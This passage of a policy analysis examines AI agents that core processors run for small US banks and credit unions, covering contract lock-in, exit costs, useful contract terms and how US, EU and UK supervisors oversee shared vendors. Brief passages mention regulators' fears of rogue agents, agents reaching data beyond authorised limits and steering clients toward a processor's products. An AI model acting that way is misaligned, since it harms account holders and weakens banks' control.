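| The model provider's name | Find out which of its other vendors use the same provider |

Some contracts let a client audit the vendor, but visiting a data center is of little use to a credit union with nobody who can test an AI model. It would help more if the vendor let the credit union run a test copy of the agent on old exceptions without posting anything. If a clerk checked 300 results and found no errors, the credit union could be about 95 percent confident that the agent gets fewer than one in a hundred wrong. At five minutes each, the checks would take 25 hours, which even a small institution can manage. Showing that the error rate is below one in a thousand would take 3,000 error-free results and 250 hours, so a small institution would need help to find rare errors. The checks would also have to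 be repeated for each new model.

### Two employees and 300 vendors

In the 2025 survey reported by Credit Union Business, about 73 percent of financial institutions had two or fewer full-time employees managing vendor risk, and more than half oversaw at least 300 vendors. Among credit unions with under $1 billion in assets, 30 percent had nobody working only on vendors. Two employees overseeing 300 vendors have, on average, about 12 working hours a year for each. But they could spend 200 hours on the core processor and still have about 11 for each of the others, so a shortage of time doesn't fully explain weak oversight of the most important vendor.

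In the survey, 20 percent of the smaller institutions sent vendors questions specifically about AI, compared with 56 percent of those with more than $10 billion in assets. The number of respondents is unconfirmed. The survey was done before vendors launched their agents in 2026, so more small institutions may be asking such questions now.

*Credit unions have an AI risk gap* (Adams, 2026) reports American Banker research in which banks were more likely than credit unions to rate the performance of AI models as a high risk. The sample size and the size of the difference are unconfirmed. Credit unions may be underestimating the risk, as the headline implies, or they may use AI for less important work than banks do, which would make a lower rating reasonable.

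An institution can't ask its vendor about AI it doesn't know it has. First Seacoast Bank told the OCC that vendors sometimes add AI to products without banks' knowledge, which creates "unknown risk" (PYMNTS, *FinTechs and Community Banks Tell OCC to Open the Data Pipes*). One bank's complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but the American Bankers Association similarly argued that without shared standards, individual banks lack the leverage to get the information they need to manage AI models. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that community bank executives want regulators to set such standards.

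Banks can't easily learn from each other either. Community banks told the OCC that non-disclosure agreements restrict what they can find out about core providers' prices, services and contract terms. A credit union that persuaded its processor to give notice of model changes might not be allowed to tell another credit union.

In its letter to the OCC, quoted in American Banker's *Banks say core provider power needs to be checked*, Fiserv opposed a public database of complaints about core providers. It argued that the database could expose confidential business information, distort competition and make banks and vendors less candid with each other. These are reasonable objections to publishing unchecked complaints, but they don't justify denying a client the logs of an agent working on that client's own accounts.

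Fiserv also pointed to annual examinations by supervisors and called the level of oversight "virtually unmatched across the financial services sector". But an inspector general argued in an audit that the OCC's program for overseeing technology providers, which clients would be relying on, lacks clear goals and metrics, according to American Banker's *OCC's Gould fleshes out goals for core provider review*.

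### Ten-year contracts and the cost of leaving

A bank that wants to leave its vendor has few alternatives. The three largest core processors serve more than 70 percent of banks and around half of credit unions, according to a 2024 Kansas City Fed study cited by American Banker. A bank that leaves one of them will often switch to another, which is also adding AI agents.

A small institution may have to wait years to leave its vendor. Contracts that ran for three years a decade ago may now run for ten, according to the Independent Bankers Association of Texas (2026), whose members have between about $50 million and $50 billion in assets. Shorter terms are available but cost much more. Many contracts also renew automatically. The American Fintech Council, a trade group, told the OCC in its *AFC Comment Letter on Community Bank Engagement with Core Service Providers* (2026) that notice deadlines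 often force banks to recommit before they can properly compare alternatives. If 500 institutions had ten-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, only about 50 could leave on schedule in any one year.

An institution that leaves its vendor early may have to pay for both ending the contract and deconversion. In an invented example, the $400 million credit union pays its processor $600,000 a year and has four years left. If the contract charges 80 percent of the remaining fees for early termination, plus $250,000 for deconversion, leaving would cost $2.17 million, or more than two thirds of a year's profit. The agent in the earlier example misposted at most $75,000 a year, or $300,000 over four years. The processor would know that the credit union would lose far more by leaving than by putting up with the agent.

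Few contracts forbid a bank from using other vendors, but a processor can get much the same result through pricing and technical limits. The American Fintech Council described discounts that depend on buying a broad set of the processor's products, and higher costs for connecting outside ones. A bank that replaces only its fraud tool might pay more for its core system, cards and online banking. The Independent Bankers Association of Texas complained that processors keep competing companies out of internet banking, online account opening and ACH payments.

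#### The conversion itself

The American Fintech Council says a core conversion takes years of planning, although the average length for a small institution is unconfirmed. Staff match each field in the old system to one in the new, run trial conversions and compare the balances. The final switch often happens over a weekend. The old system stops accepting transactions, staff load the last day's data into the new one, and the institution reopens on Monday.

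A small mismatch between the old and new core systems can affect thousands of people. If the old one counts loan interest from the day a payment arrives and the new one from the due date, many borrowers' balances will be slightly wrong. Recurring payments can fail if account numbers change. Members may have to enroll again for online banking, and many will call the same few employees at once.

The old processor also controls the data that the new one needs. The Independent Bankers Association of Texas said that some processors restrict a bank's access to its own data even when the bank is willing to pay the deconversion costs. PYMNTS reported that banks told the ABA they had waited 12 to 18 months for basic data to support new projects, and moving to another core takes far more data than most new projects do. Leaving is therefore too slow to fix the problem of an agent that is making mistakes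 today. It would be slower still if hundreds of clients tried to leave together, because rival processors have a limited number of conversion teams.

#### What the processors say about fees

Processors have a reasonable case for some of these charges. They spend money setting up a new client and recover it over the contract, and exporting years of records takes work. Some banks told the OCC that longer contracts may bring lower prices, and that rival processors sometimes cover part of the termination fee. A rival that does so must recover the money, probably through another long contract.

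Fiserv argued more broadly in its letter that spreading development costs across thousands of institutions gives small banks services they could not afford to build, and it cited falling prices per account as evidence that the market works. But the cost of computing has also fallen, and a processor can charge little for each account while charging customers a great deal to leave. The positions of FIS and Jack Henry are unconfirmed.

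Banks rate their processors as mediocre. In an ABA poll cited by the OCC, institutions rated their overall satisfaction at 3.19 on a scale of 1 to 5 and their processors' effectiveness at 2.78. In a 2025 survey by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, fewer than 60 percent of community banks were at least "somewhat satisfied" with core services. The sample sizes are unconfirmed. These results could mean that unhappy banks are stuck, but also that many are only mildly unhappy and see no reason to go through a conversion.

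Some clients leave, as Fiserv found when it planned to merge its core systems. A client facing a forced conversion has to do much of the work of switching even if it stays, so a rival's offer looks much better. The threat to leave therefore seems to work best when the vendor makes staying a lot of work. When the vendor instead adds an agent to a core the client already uses, the client has to do almost nothing to accept it.

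### Whether AI loosens the tie or tightens it

Revell (2026), in *It's time for community banks to break free of 'core' limitations*, says that enterprise AI licenses, which let a company's staff use a general AI model, give community banks a chance to get past their core vendors' limits. A small bank could use such a license to write its own daily reports from exported data instead of buying an agent from its core processor. For that work, the bank would contract directly with the model provider, which would no longer be a fourth party, and the bank could ask it about model changes. American Banker reported that Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, said in March 2026 that AI could help level the playing field for small banks.

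AI might make conversions faster too. Much of the work consists of matching fields, writing programs to move data and comparing balances, and AI models do these tasks well. Fiserv said AI had saved months on its new card feature, which suggests how large the savings could be. But a bank that had to wait a year for its data and had four years left on its contract would gain little if AI cut six months of technical work to two. Whether any small bank has used AI to complete a conversion faster is unconfirmed.

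A bank could also move only part of its core elsewhere. The American Fintech Council described "off-core" ledgers, which hold account records outside the main core, mirror the bank's general ledger and reconcile with the core periodically. Such a ledger could give a bank the independent record that Synapse's partner banks lacked. The council represents technology companies that could benefit from selling these systems, so its support for them deserves somewhat less weight. It also said banks hesitate because they don't know what examiners will accept and believe regulators have in effect approved the big processors. ICBA reported that examiners pay closer attention when a bank works with a newer technology company.

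The opposing view is that better software won't overcome the market's structure. Vigna (2026) writes in *It will take more than an AI wand to dislodge bank core providers* that challengers struggle to win business from the three big processors because of how competition in the industry works. Long contracts and bundled discounts would hold back a challenger with an excellent AI product as much as any other.

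Agents inside the core could make leaving even harder. Over two years, a credit union might adjust its exceptions agent's limits, correct how the agent handles local employers' payrolls and build up a long record of the agent's decisions. All of this would sit on the processor's platform, so a new processor's agent would have to start again. The clerks who used to do the work might also have left. There is no direct evidence of this effect yet, because the agents are only months old and no client is known to have left a core after adopting one. The best indirect evidence is the number of other products that Fiserv's core clients already buy, each of which complicates a move.

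AI will probably reduce a bank's dependence on its core provider for work that only reads data and increase it for work that changes account records. A bank can connect its own reporting tool to a new core fairly easily, but an agent that posts payments has to fit one core's rules and permissions. Even the reporting tool needs data, though, and the ABA complained that some processors "treat APIs as a premium feature rather than baseline infrastructure". An API lets one program use another's data or functions. The association wants core providers to support basic standards for exporting data securely, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers recommendations for improving third-party supervision* (2026). Such standards would help a bank both build its own tools and leave its provider.

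### When the clients own the vendor

Credit unions that own their vendor through a CUSO can use the board they elect to hold back an AI agent, but each one's influence depends on the number of owners. With 12 equal owners, each has about 8 percent of the vote. With 400, each has 0.25 percent, and a single credit union that wants a change has little more influence than a Fiserv customer.

It is less clear that owners get better information. Directors see internal reports, but confidentiality duties may stop them from passing these on to the other owners. A client that owns no share may see nothing extra. The NCUA can inspect a CUSO's books, but not every client can. A listed processor, by contrast, has to publish its accounts and usually answers investors' questions in public. Clients could learn about Fiserv's poor survey ranking and its planned support agents from the transcript of its investor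 day.

CU\*Answers' detailed report on its practice switch to Las Vegas shows that a cooperative can be open about its operations, but one report can't show that cooperatives are generally more open than listed companies. Owners also have mixed motives. They share the profit if the CUSO sells agents to other credit unions, and an owner that wants to leave may have to find a buyer for its stake as well as a new core processor. Ownership probably gives credit unions real control over a small CUSO, but it is unconfirmed whether they also get better contract terms or earlier warning of changes.

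### The contract terms that matter most for agents

The most useful contract term is probably one that requires advance notice, for example 30 days, before the vendor adds AI to a service or changes the model. The notice should name the model provider, and the client should be able to test the new version and keep it switched off. This protects members before any money moves, and a credit union can use it without leaving its core provider. The term should also cover AI agents that the vendor uses in its own operations if they can change the client's records.

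The contract should also list what the agent may do, cap the amounts it can move, and require the client's written consent for any new permission. The client should receive its own logs every day in a format that another company's software can read. It should also receive the agent's combined error count for all clients.

Compensation matters less for ordinary mistakes. Vendors often limit their liability to a number of months' fees, and for the credit union paying $600,000 a year, a limit of one year's fees would cover $75,000 of misposted payments. The limit would matter much more if an agent damaged the whole ledger. The credit union would benefit more from a right to leave without a termination charge if the error rate stayed above an agreed level for three months. In the earlier example, that right would remove $1.92 million of the $2.17 million cost of leaving and give the vendor a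 much stronger reason to fix the agent.

It is unconfirmed whether any small institution has obtained these terms. Fiserv built some of these safeguards into agentOS, but a product feature protects a bank less than a contract term because the vendor may be able to change the feature. First Seacoast's complaint about unannounced AI suggests that some banks don't even get basic notice. But in January ICBA chose ICI Consulting to help its members negotiate with vendors and praised the firm's "core and AI negotiation consultants", so at least some small banks are probably asking for better terms.

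Regulators could make favorable contract terms easier for small banks to get. The OCC asked about a registry in which core providers would report their contract terms and banks could see some or all of them. A small bank could then point to a term its vendor had already given another customer. But Covington expects debate over whether the OCC has the power to pursue such ideas or to deal with weak competition among vendors. ICBA opposes new mandates and price controls on processors. The Innovative Payments Association (2026) argued that existing rules are enough, although its letter was mostly about partnerships between banks and fintech companies.

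The FDIC's planned certification body could write some of these terms into a standard, but talks were still at an early stage in August, according to *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026). The September joint statement does not change existing contracts.

A small institution may be able to bargain with its processor before regulators act or its core contract ends. When the processor offers it an optional agent, the institution can refuse, and the processor needs early clients to show that the product works. That makes it a good time to ask for notice, logs and the right to drop the agent itself without a fee. If the processor instead adds the agent to a service the institution already buys, the institution may have nothing to sign and no such chance to bargain.

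## Whether supervisors treat vendors' AI agents as a systemic risk

No supervisor is known to have treated AI agents at shared vendors as a systemic risk. US agencies have written about AI at individual banks and, separately, about the vendors that banks share, but they have barely connected the two. Federal bank regulators could probably use the Bank Service Company Act to demand that a core processor notify all its client banks of model changes, which a small bank may be unable to secure on its own.

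If a bank lets an agent approve loans without testing it, the bank's own examiner can find that out. If 800 banks keep their accounts with one processor, anyone with the processor's client list can see that, whether or not the processor uses AI. But an agent that posts payments for all 800 could pass every bank's own review and still fail at all of them on the same day. Someone has to examine the agent and the client list together to foresee that failure.

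### Model guidance that leaves out agents

On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition includes credit scores but not simple spreadsheet sums. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they consider such models "novel and rapidly evolving".

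The guidance covers how a bank develops, tests and monitors its models, including those it buys from vendors. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, of which the US has fewer than a hundred. It might also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or does business that is unusual for a community bank. Supervisors won't criticize a bank for ignoring the guidance.

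Suppose a vendor's fraud score, built with ordinary statistics, flags a payment, and an agent then decides whether to release it. Because of the exclusion, the guidance covers the score at a large bank but not the agent's decision. It probably has little bearing on either at a small bank.

Two opinion articles in American Banker disagree about whether this was wise. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the 2011 framework did not suit large language models but objects that the regulators removed it without replacing it. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the regulators, arguing that nobody can fully validate a model whose behavior changes after deployment. That is true of a single validation before launch, but it is a weaker reason to leave out monitoring, because a bank can count an agent's errors every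 month however often the model changes.

In April, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned in June, and it is unconfirmed whether the agencies have issued it since.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. In a footnote, the OCC defines "super intelligence", or SI, as the technologies that the law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term does not mean a machine cleverer than people here. The footnote cites an executive order published in October.

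James Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin accompanying the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). AI helped prepare the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

The OCC's framework creates no duties for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to use it to assess their own AI. Examiners may use it alongside their existing methods, and should tailor their work to a community bank's size and to what its AI can do. A bank's compliance officer will probably read it anyway. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework shows what examiners may consider, including testing, vendor management and the degree of human oversight.

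The OCC also told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. In its view, AI can add to or change the risks a bank already manages, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. This approach makes sense for one bank, because a customer whose paycheck is misposted has the same problem whether a clerk or an AI agent made the error. It is less useful when many banks share an agent, because the agent's errors may look like ordinary operational losses at each bank until someone adds them together.

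#### Ranking agents by what they can do

The framework has sixteen components, including permitted use, human control, testing and operational resilience. Its main principle is that controls could tighten as the possible consequences of an agent's failure grow. A bank may therefore rank its uses of AI by their consequences, how much authority the AI has and how closely people oversee it, more than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

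On that basis, the agent that enters loans into First Interstate Bank's core would rank above the FIS agent that collects evidence for a financial crime investigator, even if both ran on equally capable models. Ranking agents this way is better than excluding them because of the technology they use, as the April guidance did.

Morrison Foerster lists other factors a bank may consider, including whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, what permissions the agent has and how it depends on other systems. A bank would reassess the agent after a material change, provided the vendor disclosed it.

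The list doesn't include the number of other banks using the same agent. An agent that one bank built for itself would rank the same as an identical one that 500 banks rent, if both had the same permissions and oversight. Morrison Foerster's "interdependencies" factor might cover the vendor's other clients, but a bank would more naturally apply it to links among its own systems.

The framework also separates two kinds of human control that vendors' marketing often blurs. With a "human in the loop", a person approves an action before the agent takes it. With a "human on the loop", a person watches the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Fiserv promises only a human on the loop for agentOS. Even that can be hard to provide, since a clerk who reviews transfers in an end-of-day report sees them too late to stop them.

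#### What it covers on vendors, resilience and concentration

Vendor risk is one of the sixteen components and takes up about a page. The OCC grouped it with testing, documentation and internal audit as components meant to provide evidence that a bank's controls keep working. An examiner would therefore probably ask what evidence the bank has about a vendor's agent, which for a small bank is usually the vendor's standard packet.

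The part on resilience covers a bank's ability to notice an agent's failure, contain it, recover and keep essential work going. For an agent with more authority, a bank may document and test how it would suspend the agent and what its staff would do instead. As a drill, a small national bank could switch off its payment-exceptions agent for a morning and have a clerk process the day's 60 exceptions by hand.

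A bank's internal reports on AI may cover concentration, along with incidents and significant changes, according to Morrison Foerster. This most likely means the bank's own dependence on a supplier, since a bank can report only what it knows. For example, its managers might discover that the exceptions agent, the customer chatbot and the lending software all use OpenAI models, so one outage could stop all three. They would not learn how many neighboring banks the same outage would stop. It is unconfirmed whether the page on vendors mentions dependence across banks.

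The framework also applies to a minority of small institutions. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. The OCC supervises the rest, roughly 900 banks, or about one in ten of the country's insured banks and credit unions. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC aren't known to have published a similar framework for the state banks they supervise. Examiners could use the OCC's questions during their joint visits to a core processor, but the OCC wrote them for visits to banks.

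### State examiners, the NCUA and the stability council

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations in September 2026, ahead of the OCC's framework. Most community banks have state charters, so these materials could affect more of them than the OCC's framework does. Examiners don't have to use the materials, which add no legal duty for banks. States that can examine vendors could put the same questions to a core processor, but it is unconfirmed whether the materials include questions about a vendor's other clients.

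The NCUA has a web page of resources to help credit unions check vendors that supply AI. There it acknowledges that the difficulties "may extend beyond traditional third-party vendor management", and lists among them understanding how an algorithm reaches decisions, protecting members' data and keeping services running. The resources come from the Treasury, the federal standards institute, the cybersecurity agency and an association that writes risk management frameworks.

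Credit unions can choose whether to use these resources. Concentration risk is mentioned once, in the description of a Treasury report on AI in financial services that credit unions might read. The NCUA can't examine vendors itself, so it has some reason to focus on helping the credit unions that use them. But a credit union with nobody working full time on vendor risk would have a lot to read and would find no error rates in it.

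Banks can use some of the same resources. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) reports that in February the Treasury issued a glossary of AI terms and a risk management framework for financial firms, the first two of six planned publications. A shared glossary makes it harder for a vendor to call a tool an "assistant" in the contract when it acts as an agent.

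FSOC approved its latest annual report in December 2025 and planned a working group on AI to study how it could strengthen the financial system and to watch for risks. The group isn't known to have reached any findings about AI agents at core processors. FSOC usually approves its annual report in December, so a new one may appear within weeks.

The agencies have dealt with shared vendors mainly in other documents. The OCC came closest to linking AI with shared vendors in its November 2025 request for information, which mentioned both AI and vendor consolidation. But the OCC asked about competition and bargaining, not about a fault affecting many banks at once. Covington read the request as a possible sign of interest in regulating vendors more directly, a change from holding each bank responsible for its own vendors. The September 2026 statement on core providers isn't known to link AI with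 shared vendors either.

### Supervisors ask more questions and get less room to criticize

Examiners have been asking banks about vendors' AI even without formal guidance. In June 2026, OCC and Federal Reserve supervisors were asking about oversight of vendors, exposure to subcontractors and plans for AI failures, according to a Reuters report summarized by PYMNTS. They asked whether AI systems could reach data beyond their authorized limits, whether banks could shut the systems down, and whether vendors and their subcontractors met the banks' standards.

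The supervisors reportedly asked only to understand how banks use AI. One bank's answer that its processor uses an Anthropic model reveals little about the financial system, but if the agencies combined three hundred such answers, they would begin to see which institutions depend on which model provider. They aren't known to be doing this.

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October some regulators feared cyberattacks on banks or rogue agents could undermine global financial stability. Three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology or AI agents in cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery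 plans.

Reporting by Anand and colleagues is the clearest sign that supervisors connect AI with systemic risk, but it comes from six unnamed people, and most of the fear is about attackers. An executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months. Anand and colleagues also reported that regulators were concerned about dependence on outside technology providers, but did not describe any regulator discussing an ordinary error by a core processor's agent.

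The OCC had a similar emphasis in its May 2026 report on risks to banks, warning that AI was increasing the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of cyberattacks and making them easier to carry out, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). It also noted that AI could help banks defend themselves. Defenses against attackers would not stop a core processor's own AI agent from crediting a paycheck to the wrong member.

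#### The August limits on criticism

While examiners were asking more questions, the OCC and FDIC narrowed what they may do with the answers. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that on August 27 the agencies finalized standards that direct examiners toward material financial risks and limit supervisory lookbacks. In a lookback, a supervisor has a bank review past transactions to find errors or harmed customers. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes the change as a move away from criticizing processes and documentation.

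Banks had complained about examiners' demands for paperwork, but with an AI agent, a gap in the process is often the only early warning. Suppose nobody at a bank has checked the vendor's agent since its model changed in June, but no customer has complained and no money is missing. An examiner who learns of this can still ask about it, but would have more trouble than before making it a formal criticism.

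The limit on lookbacks could matter if an agent misposted payments for 60 days, because someone would have to search two months of entries to find the affected customers who had not complained. A bank might do that voluntarily, but the agencies have made it harder for themselves to require it. The exact conditions under which they can still require it are unconfirmed.

Examiners may also visit small national banks less often. On September 10, the OCC issued an interim rule that made more banks eligible for the longer examination cycle, which is normally 18 months instead of 12. The model behind a vendor's AI agent could therefore change more times between visits.

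#### Politicians who want more

Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators in October to withdraw the policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports her warning that the policies could hold back the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. Withdrawing them would give examiners more freedom at each bank, but it would not give anyone a view of all the banks that share an agent.

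A group of state attorneys general wrote to Congress in September. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and that the attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. They went further than any US bank supervisor in calling AI a threat to the financial system. It is unconfirmed whether the letter discusses vendors to small institutions.

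In a June letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Senator Mark Warner argued that an AI agent should owe a duty of loyalty to whoever it acts for, as a trustee or lawyer does (Warner, 2026). For agents at core processors, this raises the question of whom they act for, because they work on a credit union's accounts while the processor writes their instructions. A duty of loyalty might stop an agent from steering its credit union toward the processor's other products, but it would do little to prevent honest mistakes, which even a loyal agent could make at 500 credit unions.

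The American Bankers Association also recommended in January that regulators examine a wider range of third-party providers, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). The recommendation wasn't specific to AI, but it could extend examinations to companies that sell AI agents but don't run banks' core systems.

### How Europe oversees the supplier

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives supervisors direct powers over banks' most important technology suppliers. It also requires banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and give it to supervisors. For services that support a critical function, the register also covers subcontractors. If a European bank used Claude through an FIS agent for such a function, its register should therefore list Anthropic as well as FIS. US banks file no comparable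 register.

European authorities use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how many financial firms depend on a supplier, how important those firms are, whether the supplier supports critical functions and how easily clients could replace it. This is close to a systemic approach, because a supplier can count as critical because of the firms that depend on it, even if each firm has managed the supplier well.

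In November 2025 the authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers, including FIS and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. FIS runs US core systems and is already under this kind of oversight for its European business. Fiserv, Jack Henry, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Google is listed for its cloud business, but it is also Jack Henry's model provider. Whether the authorities added an AI company in 2026 is unconfirmed.

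The authorities can demand documents from a critical supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. If it refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, they can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day, for up to six months. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be about $270,000 a day, or $50 million over six months. The supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national supervisors can then make banks suspend their use of the service. That would be as disruptive for a small bank in Europe as for one in the United States.

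DORA's most direct oversight also appears to leave out the suppliers most like a CUSO. DORA exempts suppliers that mainly serve their own financial group, including banks that belong to the same mutual protection scheme. Finanz Informatik and Atruvia, which run core systems for Germany's savings banks and cooperative banks, are the nearest European counterparts to a core processor owned by credit unions. Both seem to fit the exemption, and neither was on the first list. German supervisors do have other powers.

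A European inspection might not protect a credit union in Ohio, because the authorities examine services to European firms and FIS may run different software for its American clients. A repair to infrastructure that serves both European and American clients, such as Amazon's cloud, could still help both groups.

### Britain and the international bodies

Britain's rules for critical third parties took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The duties on testing, reporting incidents and managing risk apply only to designated suppliers. A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any, and any designations since then are unconfirmed.

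The Bank of England has come closer than US agencies to describing how a shared model could cause trouble. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, warned about relying on a few AI suppliers that banks could not quickly replace. It also warned that a weakness common to widely used models might lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. The second warning is close to the problem of a shared agent, but the committee was writing about finance in general, not vendors to small banks, and it set no requirements.

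The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the main economies, studied dependence on AI suppliers in October 2025 and found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and had gaps in their data. It has since drafted a report on "sound practices" for firms adopting AI, which Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve discussed in a speech reprinted by Regulatory Dispatch (2026), a newsletter for community bankers. Bowman said the FSB wanted to finish the report for the G20 in 2026, during the US presidency of the group. The FSB can't bind national regulators, so the report's effect would depend on whether they use it.

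The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in October 2026 against "complacency" in financial markets, according to Anand and colleagues. It is unconfirmed whether the IMF discussed banks' dependence on a few AI companies. The IMF and similar bodies mostly study large banks and international markets, so they could easily overlook a core processor with 800 small American clients.

### Why supervisors have held back

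One good reason for supervisors to be cautious about detailed rules is that the technology changes quickly. A rule on how to test an agent could be out of date before banks had finished complying with it. The OCC plans to update its framework regularly for that reason. A binding rule takes far longer to amend, and banks would have to keep using an obsolete method in the meantime.

Much of the law already applies to banks' use of AI. For example, a bank must correct payment errors by the legal deadlines, whatever caused them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in May 2025 that regulators mainly oversee AI with existing laws, guidance and examinations, as PYMNTS reported. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that some of examiners' existing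 tools can help ensure banks' AI systems operate safely.

New requirements meant to make agents safer could also make concentration worse. If each bank had to produce a 100-page validation file for every agent, the largest core processors could write one file and give it to all their clients. A small software company with 20 clients would have to spread the same cost over far fewer customers. Some banks would then drop the small company, and more banks would rely on the same few agents.

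The evidence for a systemic threat is also incomplete. Small institutions hold a modest share of the country's deposits, and no AI agent at a core processor is publicly known to have caused a serious failure, so calling these agents systemic today would be a forecast. Supervisors may also be doing more than they disclose, since their reports on core processors are confidential.

These are strong arguments against telling every small bank how to validate an agent, but much weaker ones against collecting information from the vendors. A list of the institutions that run each agent, with the model behind it, would not depend on any testing method and would cost a core processor little to produce. It would also not push banks toward the largest vendors, because a company with 20 clients would have only a short list to write. The list would also help show whether the worry about systemic risk is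 exaggerated.

### What no document yet covers

Sorted by subject and legal force, the main documents look like this.

| Document | What it addresses | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | Models at one bank, excluding generative and agentic AI | Nobody |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | AI at one bank, including agents | Nobody; examiners may use it |
| State examiners' materials, September 2026 | AI at one bank | Nobody; examiners may use them |
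| NCUA's AI page | AI that one credit union buys | Nobody |
| OCC request for information, November 2025 | Shared vendors, with AI listed among their services | Nobody |
| US statement on core providers, September 2026 | Shared vendors | Nobody |
| DORA | Shared technology suppliers, including FIS | EU financial firms and critical suppliers |
| UK critical third parties regime | Shared suppliers | Suppliers that the Treasury designates |

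European and U.S. supervisors are not known to set requirements specifically for an AI agent that many institutions run through one vendor. Existing laws would let them examine such an agent, but only if they chose to ask about it. Under DORA, European authorities could do so if the vendor were designated a critical supplier, because they can ask those suppliers about any technology behind their services. In the United States, examiners could use the Bank Service Company Act if the vendor served banks.

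No published US document requires a core processor to tell regulators how many institutions run an agent or which model it uses, to release a new version to a few clients first, or to keep the old version available. A careful processor probably does all of this anyway for its own commercial reasons.

Error reporting has a similar gap. Since 2022, a joint federal rule has required vendors to tell their bank clients about any computer-security incident that disrupts or degrades service for at least four hours, or is likely to. The banks must report the most serious incidents to their regulator within 36 hours. If an agent sends one payment in a hundred to the wrong person, the errors may not trigger the rule at any single bank, because the service is still running and each bank sees only a few of them. The vendor could see the total, but the rule requires it to notify its clients, not the regulators.

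There is also no public plan for stopping a shared agent. When ransomware hit C-Edge, India's payments authority could disconnect the vendor within days because the authority ran the payment systems. A US core processor could switch off its own agent at every client, and bank regulators might be able to order it to. But no published document specifies who would decide if the processor disagreed, who would warn the credit unions among its clients, or how 500 institutions would process 20,000 payment exceptions by hand the next morning.
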